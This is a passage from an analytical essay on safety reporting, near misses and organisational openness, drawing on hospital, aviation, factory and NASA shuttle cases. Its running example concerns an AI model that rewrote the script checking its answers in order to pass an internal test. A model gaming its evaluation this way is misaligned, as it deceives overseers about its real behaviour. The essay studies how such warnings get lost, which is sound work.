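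The effect on lawsuits is small. NAVEX's *ROI of Hotline Reporting* (2022), a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that companies with more hotline use had 6.9 per cent fewer major lawsuits over three years than similar companies with less. NAVEX supplied the data and has an interest in the result because it sells hotlines, although the two researchers work at universities.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) suggests that managers who hear about a problem early can deal with it before it reaches a court. Stubben and Welch describe a high number of reports as a sign that management is trying to address problems early. That is plausible, but well-run companies may simply have both more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies used their hotlines less if they were growing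 fast, had weak financial controls or showed signs of manipulating their earnings. Any of these could lead to lawsuits, however much the hotline was used.

NAVEX's summary contains another hint that good management explains part of the result. Companies with busier hotlines also had a return on assets up to 2.8 per cent higher. A hotline might save a company some legal costs, but it seems unlikely to raise profits that much by itself. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing similar companies, but nobody can match companies on every aspect of good management.

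The study's findings also may not apply to technical risk. An employee who sees a colleague stealing knows that it is wrong and roughly whom to tell, but Ruth wasn't sure what she had found and would not have thought of it as misconduct. The next section covers experiments that test whether hotlines respond properly when contacted, which avoid some of the problems of comparing companies.

### Six million hospital reports

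English hospitals have collected far more reports than American aviation, and in less time. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) uses 5.9 million reports filed between 2003 and 2013 by staff of 148 trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. About 70 per cent of the incidents did no harm, and 0.9 per cent led to severe harm or death.

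The researchers compared each trust's number of reports per 100 admissions in 2011 with other information about the trust. Asterisks again mark statistically significant correlations.

| Compared with a trust's reporting rate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were | −0.01 |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 |
| Staff say they saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 |
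| Staff say they reported an incident in the past month | 0.18* |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26* |
| Staff say they hear about changes made because of reports | 0.20* |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18* |

Trusts with more reports were neither safer nor more dangerous by the available measures. Their reporting rates were correlated with whether staff said they reported incidents, but not significantly with whether staff said they had seen any. We would expect this if the rates mostly reflect reporting habits, though all the correlations are weak. Reporting was linked about as strongly to hearing about changes as to punishment, which somewhat supports the idea that people stay silent because they think reporting is pointless.

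The paper's tables don't support the claim in its abstract that hospitals with more reports had significantly fewer legal claims, a result that would fit well with the hotline study. The correlation of −0.15 could easily be chance, and the link was even less certain once the researchers adjusted for other differences between trusts. Trusts with more reports of *harm* had more claims.

Reporting may still be useful despite its near-zero correlation with deaths. Most hospital deaths are unavoidable, so even a large reduction in fatal mistakes might barely change a trust's death rate. Dangerous hospitals also have more incidents to report, which could mask any reduction in deaths that reporting brings about.

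Howell and colleagues also cite research in which the English system captured only about 5 per cent of the errors that harmed patients. A review of American hospitals found that their systems captured 14 per cent of harmful events. When reporting is this low, small changes in how often staff report have a large effect on the figures. If staff go from reporting 5 per cent of errors to 10 per cent, the number of reports doubles without any change in safety.

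### What airlines learn from near misses

Even when staff report a near miss, managers may not treat it as a warning. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that American airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. After near misses, they improved only where there were obvious signs of serious danger.

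In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen praises airlines for paying more attention to near misses than any other industry. But he thinks they focus on risks that have caused accidents, and that harmless-looking near misses "might be slipping through the cracks".

Airlines may improve after an alarming event for reasons other than learning. One is pressure from regulators and journalists. Another is that an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one, whatever the airline does. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that airlines learn from near misses that look harmless.

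Ruth's discovery was a near miss of this kind, because no customer was harmed and the second run went well. If AI companies behave like airlines, they will respond more readily to a model that damages a customer's files than to one that cheats on an internal test, even if the same tendency causes both behaviours.

### When nobody puts the reports together

A company that encourages reporting needs people to read the reports. If staff file 100 reports a week and the safety team can read 80, 1,040 reports will be waiting after a year. A new report will then wait 13 weeks unless someone marks it as urgent. Staff who hear nothing for three months will probably report less. As fewer reports come in, the backlog shrinks, and managers may think they have solved the problem.

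NASA avoids this by reading every report quickly and studying only some in depth. In 2023 it received 408 reports per working day, and two analysts read each one. If each reading took ten minutes, this step alone would still occupy 17 people full time. NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports, so most of the effort goes on reports that never lead to an alert.

The railway system also had problems with handling reports and acting on them. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that reports took too long to process and often lacked detail, and that railways had trouble carrying out and tracking fixes. Of the fixes the railways recorded, 43.5 per cent were administrative or organisational and only 15.5 per cent were engineering changes. An administrative fix such as a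 new instruction costs less than an engineering change such as a new signal, but it works only if people remember to follow it.

Reading reports one at a time can also hide a pattern. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In the years before, pilots and controllers had reported close calls between helicopters and airliners there to several systems, including NASA's. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, sets out what happened to this information. (Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents.)

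One FAA computer system searched flight data for risky situations and flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near collisions. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally look for pilots' reports of the same event. The airline involved in the crash reviewed its own collision warnings, but often months late and without access to the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other.

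An NTSB official told the board that FAA managers also often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. But more reports would not necessarily have prevented the crash, because the FAA already had thousands of records of aircraft passing close together. It needed someone to map them and the authority to move the helicopter route.

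### Telling more reporting from more danger

A company can learn more from its reports if it looks at how serious they are. In the example of Team B, suppose that one event in ten is serious and that staff always report serious events because they are hard to hide. Before the reform, B's eight reports consist of four serious events and four minor ones. Here are the two explanations for the later rise to 18:

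| | Serious reports | Minor reports | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| After: safer work, more reporting | 3 | 15 | 17% |
| After: more dangerous work, same reporting | 9 | 9 | 50% |

If staff are reporting more and the work is safer, the number of serious reports falls while the number of minor ones rises. The British Airways reports from the 1990s, described earlier, followed a similar pattern. But the person who files a report usually judges how serious the incident was, and different staff report different kinds of incident. In the English hospitals, doctors were more likely than other staff to report deaths, while pharmacies reported many incidents that did no harm. A hospital that persuaded more doctors to report could therefore seem to become more dangerous.

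Response times help explain changes in the number of reports, though they are a poor measure of how dangerous the work is. If reports fall after replies have slowed from a week to three months, staff have probably given up on reporting. A fall while replies are still prompt is better evidence that fewer things are going wrong.

The most useful check is a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. Suppose a program scans Team B's logs after the reform and finds 20 events, of which staff had also reported 12. That suggests staff report about 60 per cent of events (12/20). Since they filed 18 reports, the total number of events is about 30 (18/0.6). In general,

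total events ≈ (events that staff reported × events that the program found) / events on both lists

Before the reform, the program might have found 25 events, including five of the eight that staff reported. The same formula gives 40 events (8 × 25/5), so the company could see that its work had become safer even though staff reports had more than doubled.

The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If obvious events tend to appear on both, the overlap will be too large and the company will underestimate the total. The estimate also leaves out events that neither staff nor the program could recognise. This matters for AI companies, which can record nearly everything their models do but can search the logs only for behaviour that somebody has thought to look for.

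The apparent reporting rate also depends on what counts as an event. Near Reagan airport, pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters in one of the main reporting programmes. Computer analysis identified about 390 cases a month, or nearly 4,700 a year, in which a plane and a helicopter came within a nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically. On that definition, pilots seem to have reported fewer than one event in 200. But of the 15,214 cases between October 2021 and December 2024, only 85 came within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically, according to Michigan Public (2025). That is about 26 a year, which is much closer to the number of reports. The pilots may have reported different events from those 85, so neither comparison gives a true reporting rate.

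The NTSB has asked the FAA to adopt one objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of them. An AI company would need to do the same for cases like Ruth's before comparing one year with the next. If it counted only edited checker scripts this year and every attempt to cheat on a test next year, its incident count would rise even if its models behaved better.

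## What happened when organisations tried to change how openly people speak

A company can't tell from its incident count whether openness made it safer, even if the count is accurate, because its models, staff and customers also change from year to year. A better test is to change how people talk about risk in some teams and compare them with similar teams that carry on as before. Researchers have done this mostly in factories and hospitals.

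### Telling supervisors what their workers hear

Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, wanted to explain why people skip precautions that protect them from injury. His explanation is that a precaution takes time and causes discomfort now, while the accident it prevents will probably never happen. A supervisor can make people more likely to take precautions by noticing safe work straight away. But many supervisors talk mainly about speed and quality, because their own bosses judge them on those.

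In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), researchers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor, and told the supervisor each week how often safety had come up. The supervisor's manager saw the figures too. According to the summary in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003), the share of conversations about safety rose from 9 to 58 per cent in the 18 groups that took part, and minor injuries fell. Neither changed in 18 comparison groups.

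This is unusually direct evidence that changing what people say at work can reduce injuries, though it covers only minor injuries at one company. Workers also wore earplugs more often, which is harder to fake than a drop in injuries, because workers might hide a cut hand from a supervisor who has started to talk about safety.

Zohar and Luria then tried a similar scheme at three more plants. Feedback lasted three months, and observers kept visiting for another four.

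| Plant | Workers | Conversations that touched on safety | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining section | 121 in whole plant | 35% to 70% | 20% to nearly 0 |
| Oil refinery, canning section | (as above) | 25% to 65% | 30% to nearly 0 |
| Pasta and baked goods | 248 | 54% to 68% | 16% to nearly 0 |
| Milk products | 187 | 15% to nearly 50% | Fell to about 30% |

After the feedback stopped, supervisors at the refinery and the milk plant still talked about safety more often than they had before it began. Zohar and Luria think this happened because senior managers had come to treat safety as part of a supervisor's job.

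These results are weaker evidence than those of the first experiment because the plants had no comparison groups. The food plant also had a new majority owner that was already pressing it to improve safety. Zohar and Luria cite strong correlations, from −0.57 to −0.91, between how often supervisors talked about safety and how often workers behaved unsafely. But two figures will correlate strongly whenever one rises for months while the other falls, whatever the cause.

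The milk plant also shows where talk has less effect. Its workers were supposed to keep doors shut, so a forklift driver had to stop, open the door, drive through, stop again and close it. By the end of the study, workers still jammed doors open about 40 per cent of the time. They faced the same kind of trade-off as Ruth. Supervisors had made safe behaviour more worthwhile, but this task still took too much effort.

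### A randomised test in one factory

*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) describes a more rigorous experiment at a company that builds large metal structures. The researchers randomly chose 13 of its 26 supervisors to receive feedback. Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to be to their supervisor when they last spoke with him. In two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, each chosen supervisor saw his team's average ratings as a bar graph and set himself a goal.

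The researchers surveyed all the teams six to eight weeks before and after the programme. Two outside safety consultants also inspected each team's work area both times, without knowing which supervisors had received feedback.

| Average score | Feedback teams, before | After | Other teams, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Teamwork, including sharing information (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 3.44 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
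| Workers' account of their own safe behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.64 |
| Inspectors' rating (1 to 10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

The inspectors' ratings are the most convincing result, because a worker's mood can't affect them. They rose by 1.78 points in the feedback teams and fell by 0.14 in the other teams. Workers' accounts of their own behaviour improved in both groups, perhaps because the phone calls reminded everyone about safety.

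The experiment has some flaws. A supervisor who was about to retire refused the feedback, so the researchers swapped him with someone from the other group. The published table of supervisors' messages also contains averages as low as 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1, so it must include an error or an unexplained change of scale. Neither problem seems likely to account for the inspectors' ratings. More seriously, nobody counted injuries, and the researchers had to cancel a follow-up planned for a year later because the company changed hands.

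Zohar's experiments changed what supervisors said to workers, but none measured whether workers then reported more hazards to supervisors. The closest measure is the teamwork scale, which includes, for example, whether people keep each other informed about work-related issues. That score rose by about half a point in the feedback teams and barely changed in the others.

An AI company could copy the method cheaply. If someone phoned Ruth's colleagues and asked what had seemed to matter to their lead when they last spoke, the lead might learn that they heard mostly about the deadline. But the metalworking supervisors also talked much less about speed, and their teams reported a lighter workload. A company racing a competitor to a release may not accept those changes, and the experiment did not measure whether output fell.

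Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, tested a broader programme with 520 employees of five health care organisations. Those in the programme ended with higher scores for safety climate and safe behaviour than a comparison group that had started with similar scores. Scores were highest among people who saw their work procedures improve and whose supervisors supported the programme. This fits the idea that people respond more to action than to encouragement, although mood may explain part of this pattern.

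*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of attempts to reduce accidents, published up to mid-2015. Programmes to improve safety climate, such as feedback and leadership training, had modest effects over short periods. Engineering changes worked better, especially if they protected workers without requiring them to decide to use them. For Ruth's company, the equivalent is to make it technically impossible for a model to edit the script that checks its answers. Such a lock would probably do more good than a campaign to encourage engineers to report edited scripts. However, the company would not have known it needed the lock until somebody reported the problem.

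### A checklist and a culture programme in Michigan

The most famous success credited partly to culture came in intensive care. Doctors often treat very ill patients through a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in or near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube, and in the early 2000s the resulting infections may have killed up to 28,000 American intensive care patients a year.

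*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, that adopted five precautions. Staff washed their hands, covered themselves and the patient with sterile barriers, cleaned the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoided inserting catheters at the groin where possible, and removed catheters that patients no longer needed. They followed a checklist and, except in emergencies, stopped any colleague who skipped a step. The units also ran a programme to improve their safety culture and used a daily goals sheet to help staff communicate.

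The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per thousand catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). A statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals estimated the reduction at 66 per cent. The improvement lasted for at least another 18 months, according to *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010).

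We cannot tell how much of this was due to the culture programme, because every unit received both parts of the package and Pronovost and colleagues did not evaluate them separately. The supply of chlorhexidine also changed, and this antiseptic kills bacteria regardless of how openly staff speak. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the organisers wrote to the chief executives, 43 hospitals kept it on the carts that staff used when inserting catheters.

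The checklist was also partly a way of changing the culture, because it listed the steps that mattered and gave staff a reason to interrupt a senior doctor who missed one. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, based on about 910 hours of observation in English intensive care units, describes a similar checklist as a way to help staff challenge poor practice. To separate the effects, researchers would have to give some units only the checklist, some only the culture programme, some both and some neither, and even then the checklist-only units would get some help with speaking up.

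The Michigan study had no comparison group. Forty of the units had no earlier infection rate because they began the programme at once, and another eight did not report one. In a later experiment, *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections*, Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 35 hospitals into two groups, one of which started a similar package seven months before the other. By the end of 2007, infections had fallen from 4.48 to 1.33 per thousand catheter-days in the early group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the late group. The early group had more room to improve, but the difference remained large after statistical adjustment. The package therefore seems to work, though the trial could not show which part of it reduced infections.

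### Similar falls without the programme in England

England copied the Michigan programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. Of its 223 intensive care units, 215 sent data. In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per thousand catheter-days over 20 months, which would have looked like another success in a simple before-and-after comparison.

But the units joined in groups at different times, and each new group started with an infection rate close to the previous group's rate after training. Rates were already falling before the training and did not fall faster afterwards. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care fell at a similar pace, although the programme did nothing to prevent them.

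The programme may still have helped. Hospitals in England had already been trying hard to reduce infections, and units waiting to join could read the training material online, so some may have started early. In *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 units to find out why the programme had apparently done no better than the existing trend. They note that this often happens with safety programmes, and that early successes often produce weaker results when repeated elsewhere.

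Infection counts also depend on how thoroughly units look for infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units in the programme varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. In a sample of 17 units, the number of blood tests for bacteria ranged from 4.8 to 39.6 per hundred patient-days, and units that test more will probably find more infections.

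Another programme, the Safer Patients Initiative, aimed to improve many kinds of care at once. *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (Benning, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2011) evaluated its first phase by comparing the four participating hospitals with 18 others. According to *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, a review of such programmes, only one of 11 changes in the staff survey favoured the participating hospitals.

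The evaluation of the second phase, *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011), compared nine hospitals in the programme with nine similar ones outside it. In both groups, use of soap and hand rub rose sharply and infections with two dangerous hospital bacteria fell sharply. The only significant difference in the staff survey was in the score for organisational climate, which favoured the hospitals outside the programme by just 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

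The programme can explain at most a small part of one result that seemed to favour it, a fall in deaths among the high-risk patients whose records the researchers checked. These patients' death rate fell from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent in the programme hospitals and rose from 17.3 to 21.4 per cent in the others. But the researchers judged fewer than 8 per cent of deaths avoidable, so preventing every avoidable death would have lowered the programme hospitals' rate by only about 0.8 percentage points, compared with the actual fall of 4.2 points.

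Benning and colleagues admit that they might have reached a different conclusion without comparison hospitals. AI companies will probably have the same difficulty separating a campaign's effect from other changes. If Ruth's company starts a campaign for openness and records half as many incidents the next year, the reason may be that it trained a better-behaved model.

### Can people learn to speak up?

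Hospitals also give staff teamwork training, which usually includes practice in raising concerns. *Saving Lives* (Hughes, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) pooled 129 studies of such training. The training improved staff knowledge, behaviour at work and patient outcomes, though the effect on patient outcomes was the smallest. Many of the studies only compared the same staff before and after the training, so they share the Michigan study's weakness.

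A randomised experiment on speaking up itself was less encouraging. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, put 71 practising anaesthetists through a simulated operation in which they had reason to challenge colleagues. Those who had attended a workshop on speaking up did not speak up significantly more than those who had not yet attended it. One obstacle the anaesthetists mentioned was that they weren't sure there was a problem. Ruth wasn't sure either, and assertiveness training would not have told her what the edited script meant.

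### What people do when others can watch them

Some attempts to increase openness rely on observing staff instead of encouraging them to speak. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in China where managers could see every production line. Researchers who took jobs on the lines found that workers had invented faster ways to do their tasks but hid them whenever a manager came near, because that was easier than explaining them. Bernstein then had curtains hung around four lines. Workers inside could still see one another, and the factory still counted what they made. Over the next five months, output on those lines was 10 to 15 per cent higher.

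The curtains let workers experiment and share what they learned, which is part of what a transparency culture is meant to achieve. But Bernstein measured output, and a team could use the same privacy to share a dangerous shortcut. An AI team that nobody can observe might find a better way to test models, or that skipping a test saves two days. The factory could tell improvements from harmful shortcuts fairly well because it checked the finished phones, but an AI company often can't tell from a finished model which tests its engineers skipped.

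Debates among central bankers are a closer parallel to a debate about an AI release. The Federal Reserve had long recorded its interest-rate committee's meetings, but most members did not learn until autumn 1993 that it kept full transcripts. The bank then agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to compare what members talked about before and after the discovery, looking especially at newer members, who had more of a reputation still to make.

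Being watched led newer members to prepare better, and they covered more topics and cited more figures when they discussed the economy. But they took less part in the debate about what to do, which fits the conformity that Prat's theory predicts. Newer members also had more influence on what their colleagues went on to discuss, so the researchers suggest that the benefit of better preparation was greater than the cost of conformity. Influence is an imperfect measure, however, since a well-prepared member can persuade colleagues to make a mistake.

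These studies suggest that an AI company should treat records of models differently from records of people. Logging everything a model does doesn't make anyone less candid, and without a log Ruth would have found nothing. Recording every remark in a release meeting may make junior staff prepare better but object less. The company could instead record only the decision, the reasons for it and any objection someone wants on file. Publishing full transcripts later would be riskier. Prat recommends delay as a remedy, but the central bankers changed how they spoke even though the public would have to wait five years to read the transcripts.

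### Calling the hotline to see who answers

Employees who want to raise a concern without going through their manager need a reporting channel that works. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) tested the integrity hotlines of about 250 companies by contacting them with enquiries about possible misconduct. Roughly one in five had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced.

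A survey would probably have missed these faults, because employees can honestly say that their company has a hotline without ever having called it. Companies could have fixed the faults in an afternoon, which suggests that nobody there had tried the hotline recently. Soltes tested only whether a message gets through and receives a reply, so a company could do well on the test and still not act on reports. An AI company could still run the same test every few months. Alongside an allegation of fraud, it could submit a technical concern to see whether the person who answers knows where to send it.

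### Mistaking luck for safety

Once a warning reaches a decision-maker, a lucky escape can make it less persuasive. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge a manager who had gone ahead with a space mission despite an unresolved problem. The manager's decision was the same in every version, but the outcome differed. People who read that the mission had escaped disaster only by luck rated the manager about as highly as those who read that it had simply succeeded. Those who read that it had failed gave the manager lower ratings.

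In another experiment, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a forecast storm that might wreck it. Of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, 75 per cent chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of those who didn't. Past survival is some evidence of safety, but everyone knew the odds of damage. Hearing about the earlier escapes seems to have made the same odds less alarming.

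Ruth's lead made a similar mistake when he treated one honest run as proof that the first run had been a fluke. A model that cheats on half its runs has a 50 per cent chance of behaving on the next one.

How someone describes a near miss can change how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more precautions after a near miss that showed how close the harm had come, and fewer after one that seemed to show their defences had held. This fits the airline records, where airlines improved only after near misses with obvious signs of danger. Writing "The model rewrote its own test and we found out by chance" might therefore have prompted a stronger response than "one checker issue, not reproduced". The experiments used hypothetical decisions, though, and an executive with a real deadline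 may be harder to persuade.

### Which steps changed, and whether harm fell

Few of these studies measured both a change in how people spoke and a change in harm.

| Study | What changed | Last measurement | Did harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zohar, one company | Supervisors raised safety more often | In the period after the programme | Minor injuries fell, but not in comparison groups |
| Zohar and Luria, three plants | Supervisors raised safety more often and workers took more care | 4 months after | Not reported |
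| Zohar and Polachek, one factory | Supervisors' messages, information sharing and inspection scores | 6 to 8 weeks after | Not measured |
| Marsteller and colleagues, 35 hospitals | Infection control and culture together | During the trial | Infections fell faster than in the comparison group |
| Benning and colleagues, 18 hospitals | Little beyond what changed elsewhere | End of the programme | Infections fell equally in both groups |

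Managers can change what they say about safety within weeks, and workers respond. There is less evidence that training makes people more willing to challenge a colleague. The most convincing reductions in serious harm came from programmes that also told staff exactly what to do, such as stopping a doctor who had not put on sterile gloves. AI companies have few safety precautions as well established as sterile gloves, so encouraging people to speak may achieve less there until companies decide how to act on what they hear.

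The effects on supervisors and workers lasted for as long as researchers tracked them, which was usually a few months. None of the studies followed individual warnings from the person who noticed a hazard to the person who could act on it, so they can't show whether more openness would have kept Ruth's finding from being lost.

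## What accident inquiries found about warnings that went unheeded

Investigators in official disaster inquiries can obtain emails, logs and testimony, so they can often establish who knew about a danger, whom they told and what happened next. The flow of information broke down at different points in four cases: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, an explosion at a Texas oil refinery, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

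### Challenger: advice that never reached the top

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. NASA planned to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and rubber stiffens in the cold and closes gaps more slowly. On the coldest earlier launch, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past some of them.

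The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the telephone conference held the evening before the launch. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, and one NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realised nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then changed the advice to "launch".

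The engineers' objections also never reached the senior NASA officials responsible for the launch. Stanley Reinartz, a project manager, told the commission that he had chosen not to pass the matter up to the next level. Nor did those officials know that one of their subordinates had formally restricted launches because of the O-rings and then waived the restriction six times in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

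The engineers' evidence was suggestive but incomplete. Gas had also leaked past the O-rings on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked. Lund later said he had found himself trying to prove the booster would fail, whereas NASA normally expected him to prove it would work. When the person raising the alarm has to prove the danger, an uncertain warning can be rejected even if everyone hears it, and Ruth could not have proved that her model would cheat again either.

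### How damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought that managers had knowingly broken safety rules in the Challenger disaster. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says the archives showed instead that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. Her explanation, the normalisation of deviance, is that an organisation can gradually come to accept departures from its own standards as normal.

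The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers came to accept known damage before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In Challenger's case, the design of the boosters did not allow for gas damage to the O-rings. When damage first appeared, engineers analysed it, judged that the shuttle could tolerate it and let flights continue. This set a precedent, and similar damage on later flights seemed to confirm their analysis. When worse damage appeared and the shuttle still returned safely, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

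NASA treated the loss of insulating foam from the shuttle's fuel tank in the same way. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers classified the problem as less serious than earlier losses of foam from the same place. The deadline they set for fixing it fell after the next launch, and they later postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last launch was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If each launch had a 12 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be about 5 per cent (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). If each had a 4 per cent chance, it would be 38 per cent. The 24 earlier flights therefore could not show that the shuttle was anywhere near safe enough, especially for a launch in colder weather than any before it.

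Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the board's report that applies her theory to Columbia, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the report is not an independent test of the theory. Under Vaughan's theory, openness also has a limit, because staff can't warn about a danger they no longer recognise. The board found no record of growing alarm about foam before Columbia's launch, whereas booster engineers had left such a record about their concerns before Challenger.

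### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam weighing about 1.7 pounds (0.8 kg) struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell whether it had damaged the wing, so they asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the military could try to take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures and eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

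Six days after the launch, the military began planning to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for them. They said no, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike. Those engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need", but nobody explained what that meant. To get the pictures, they had to show that the damage was serious, which they could not do without the pictures.

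Rodney Rocha, one of the leaders of the analysis, drafted an email to his managers calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it, he quoted NASA's own safety posters, which read "If it's not safe, say so". He did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Some of his colleagues later told investigators they had feared ridicule if they pressed the point.

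The engineers' analysis was also poor. They used software that its developers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam was about 400 times that size. The software predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers assumed the prediction was too high. They told managers their results were uncertain but left out a slide on the need for better pictures. A manager then reduced their presentation to a short spoken summary that omitted the uncertainties, much as a manager at Ruth's company reduced her finding to part of a green slide.

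In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011), Rocha admits that his team was wrong to report "no safety of flight issue", so managers had heard a reassuring conclusion from the engineers themselves. Some managers also believed that nobody could repair the wing in orbit, so they saw little point in finding out whether it was damaged. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. Rocha thinks we will probably never know whether anyone could have saved them.

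### A shuttle launch that waited

Six years later, NASA handled a similar warning much better. During a launch in November 2008, a piece broke off a hydrogen flow valve on the shuttle Endeavour. Endeavour landed safely, but the next shuttle due to fly, Discovery, used the same kind of valve. A loose fragment might puncture a hydrogen line, which could be catastrophic.

Kohut and Cohen (2013), in *Getting to "Yes"*, describe what followed. At the first launch review, on 3 February 2009, engineers said they did not understand the problem well enough to estimate the risk. The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours and involved more than a hundred people. Shuttle programme managers recommended accepting the risk and flying, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-119* (2009). During that review, an engineer took a phone call and then had to tell the room that a reassuring test had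 used the wrong material.

The chairman, Bill Gerstenmaier, described how a delay would affect the schedule, which some people took as pressure to approve the launch. But he then gave each group 40 minutes to confer and asked for its recommendation. The engineering and safety groups said they were not ready, so NASA postponed the launch without setting a new date. Over the next two weeks, engineers developed a way to check the valves for cracks without making them unusable. Discovery launched on 15 March and completed its mission safely.

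In this case, "we don't know" was enough reason to wait. Gerstenmaier also asked every group for an answer, so nobody had to interrupt a meeting that was heading towards approval. Joyce Seriale-Grush, who had received a copy of Rocha's request for pictures in 2003, attended the review and said afterwards that people had listened this time. "It didn't always used to be that way," she said.

Kohut and Cohen were writing in NASA's own magazine. Nobody knows whether a valve would have broken if Discovery had flown in February. The improvement also may not have lasted. Rocha wrote in 2011 that managers listen most carefully just after an accident and less as time passes. He thought NASA was slipping back into asking engineers to prove that a flight was unsafe.

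### Texas City: a good record on the wrong risk

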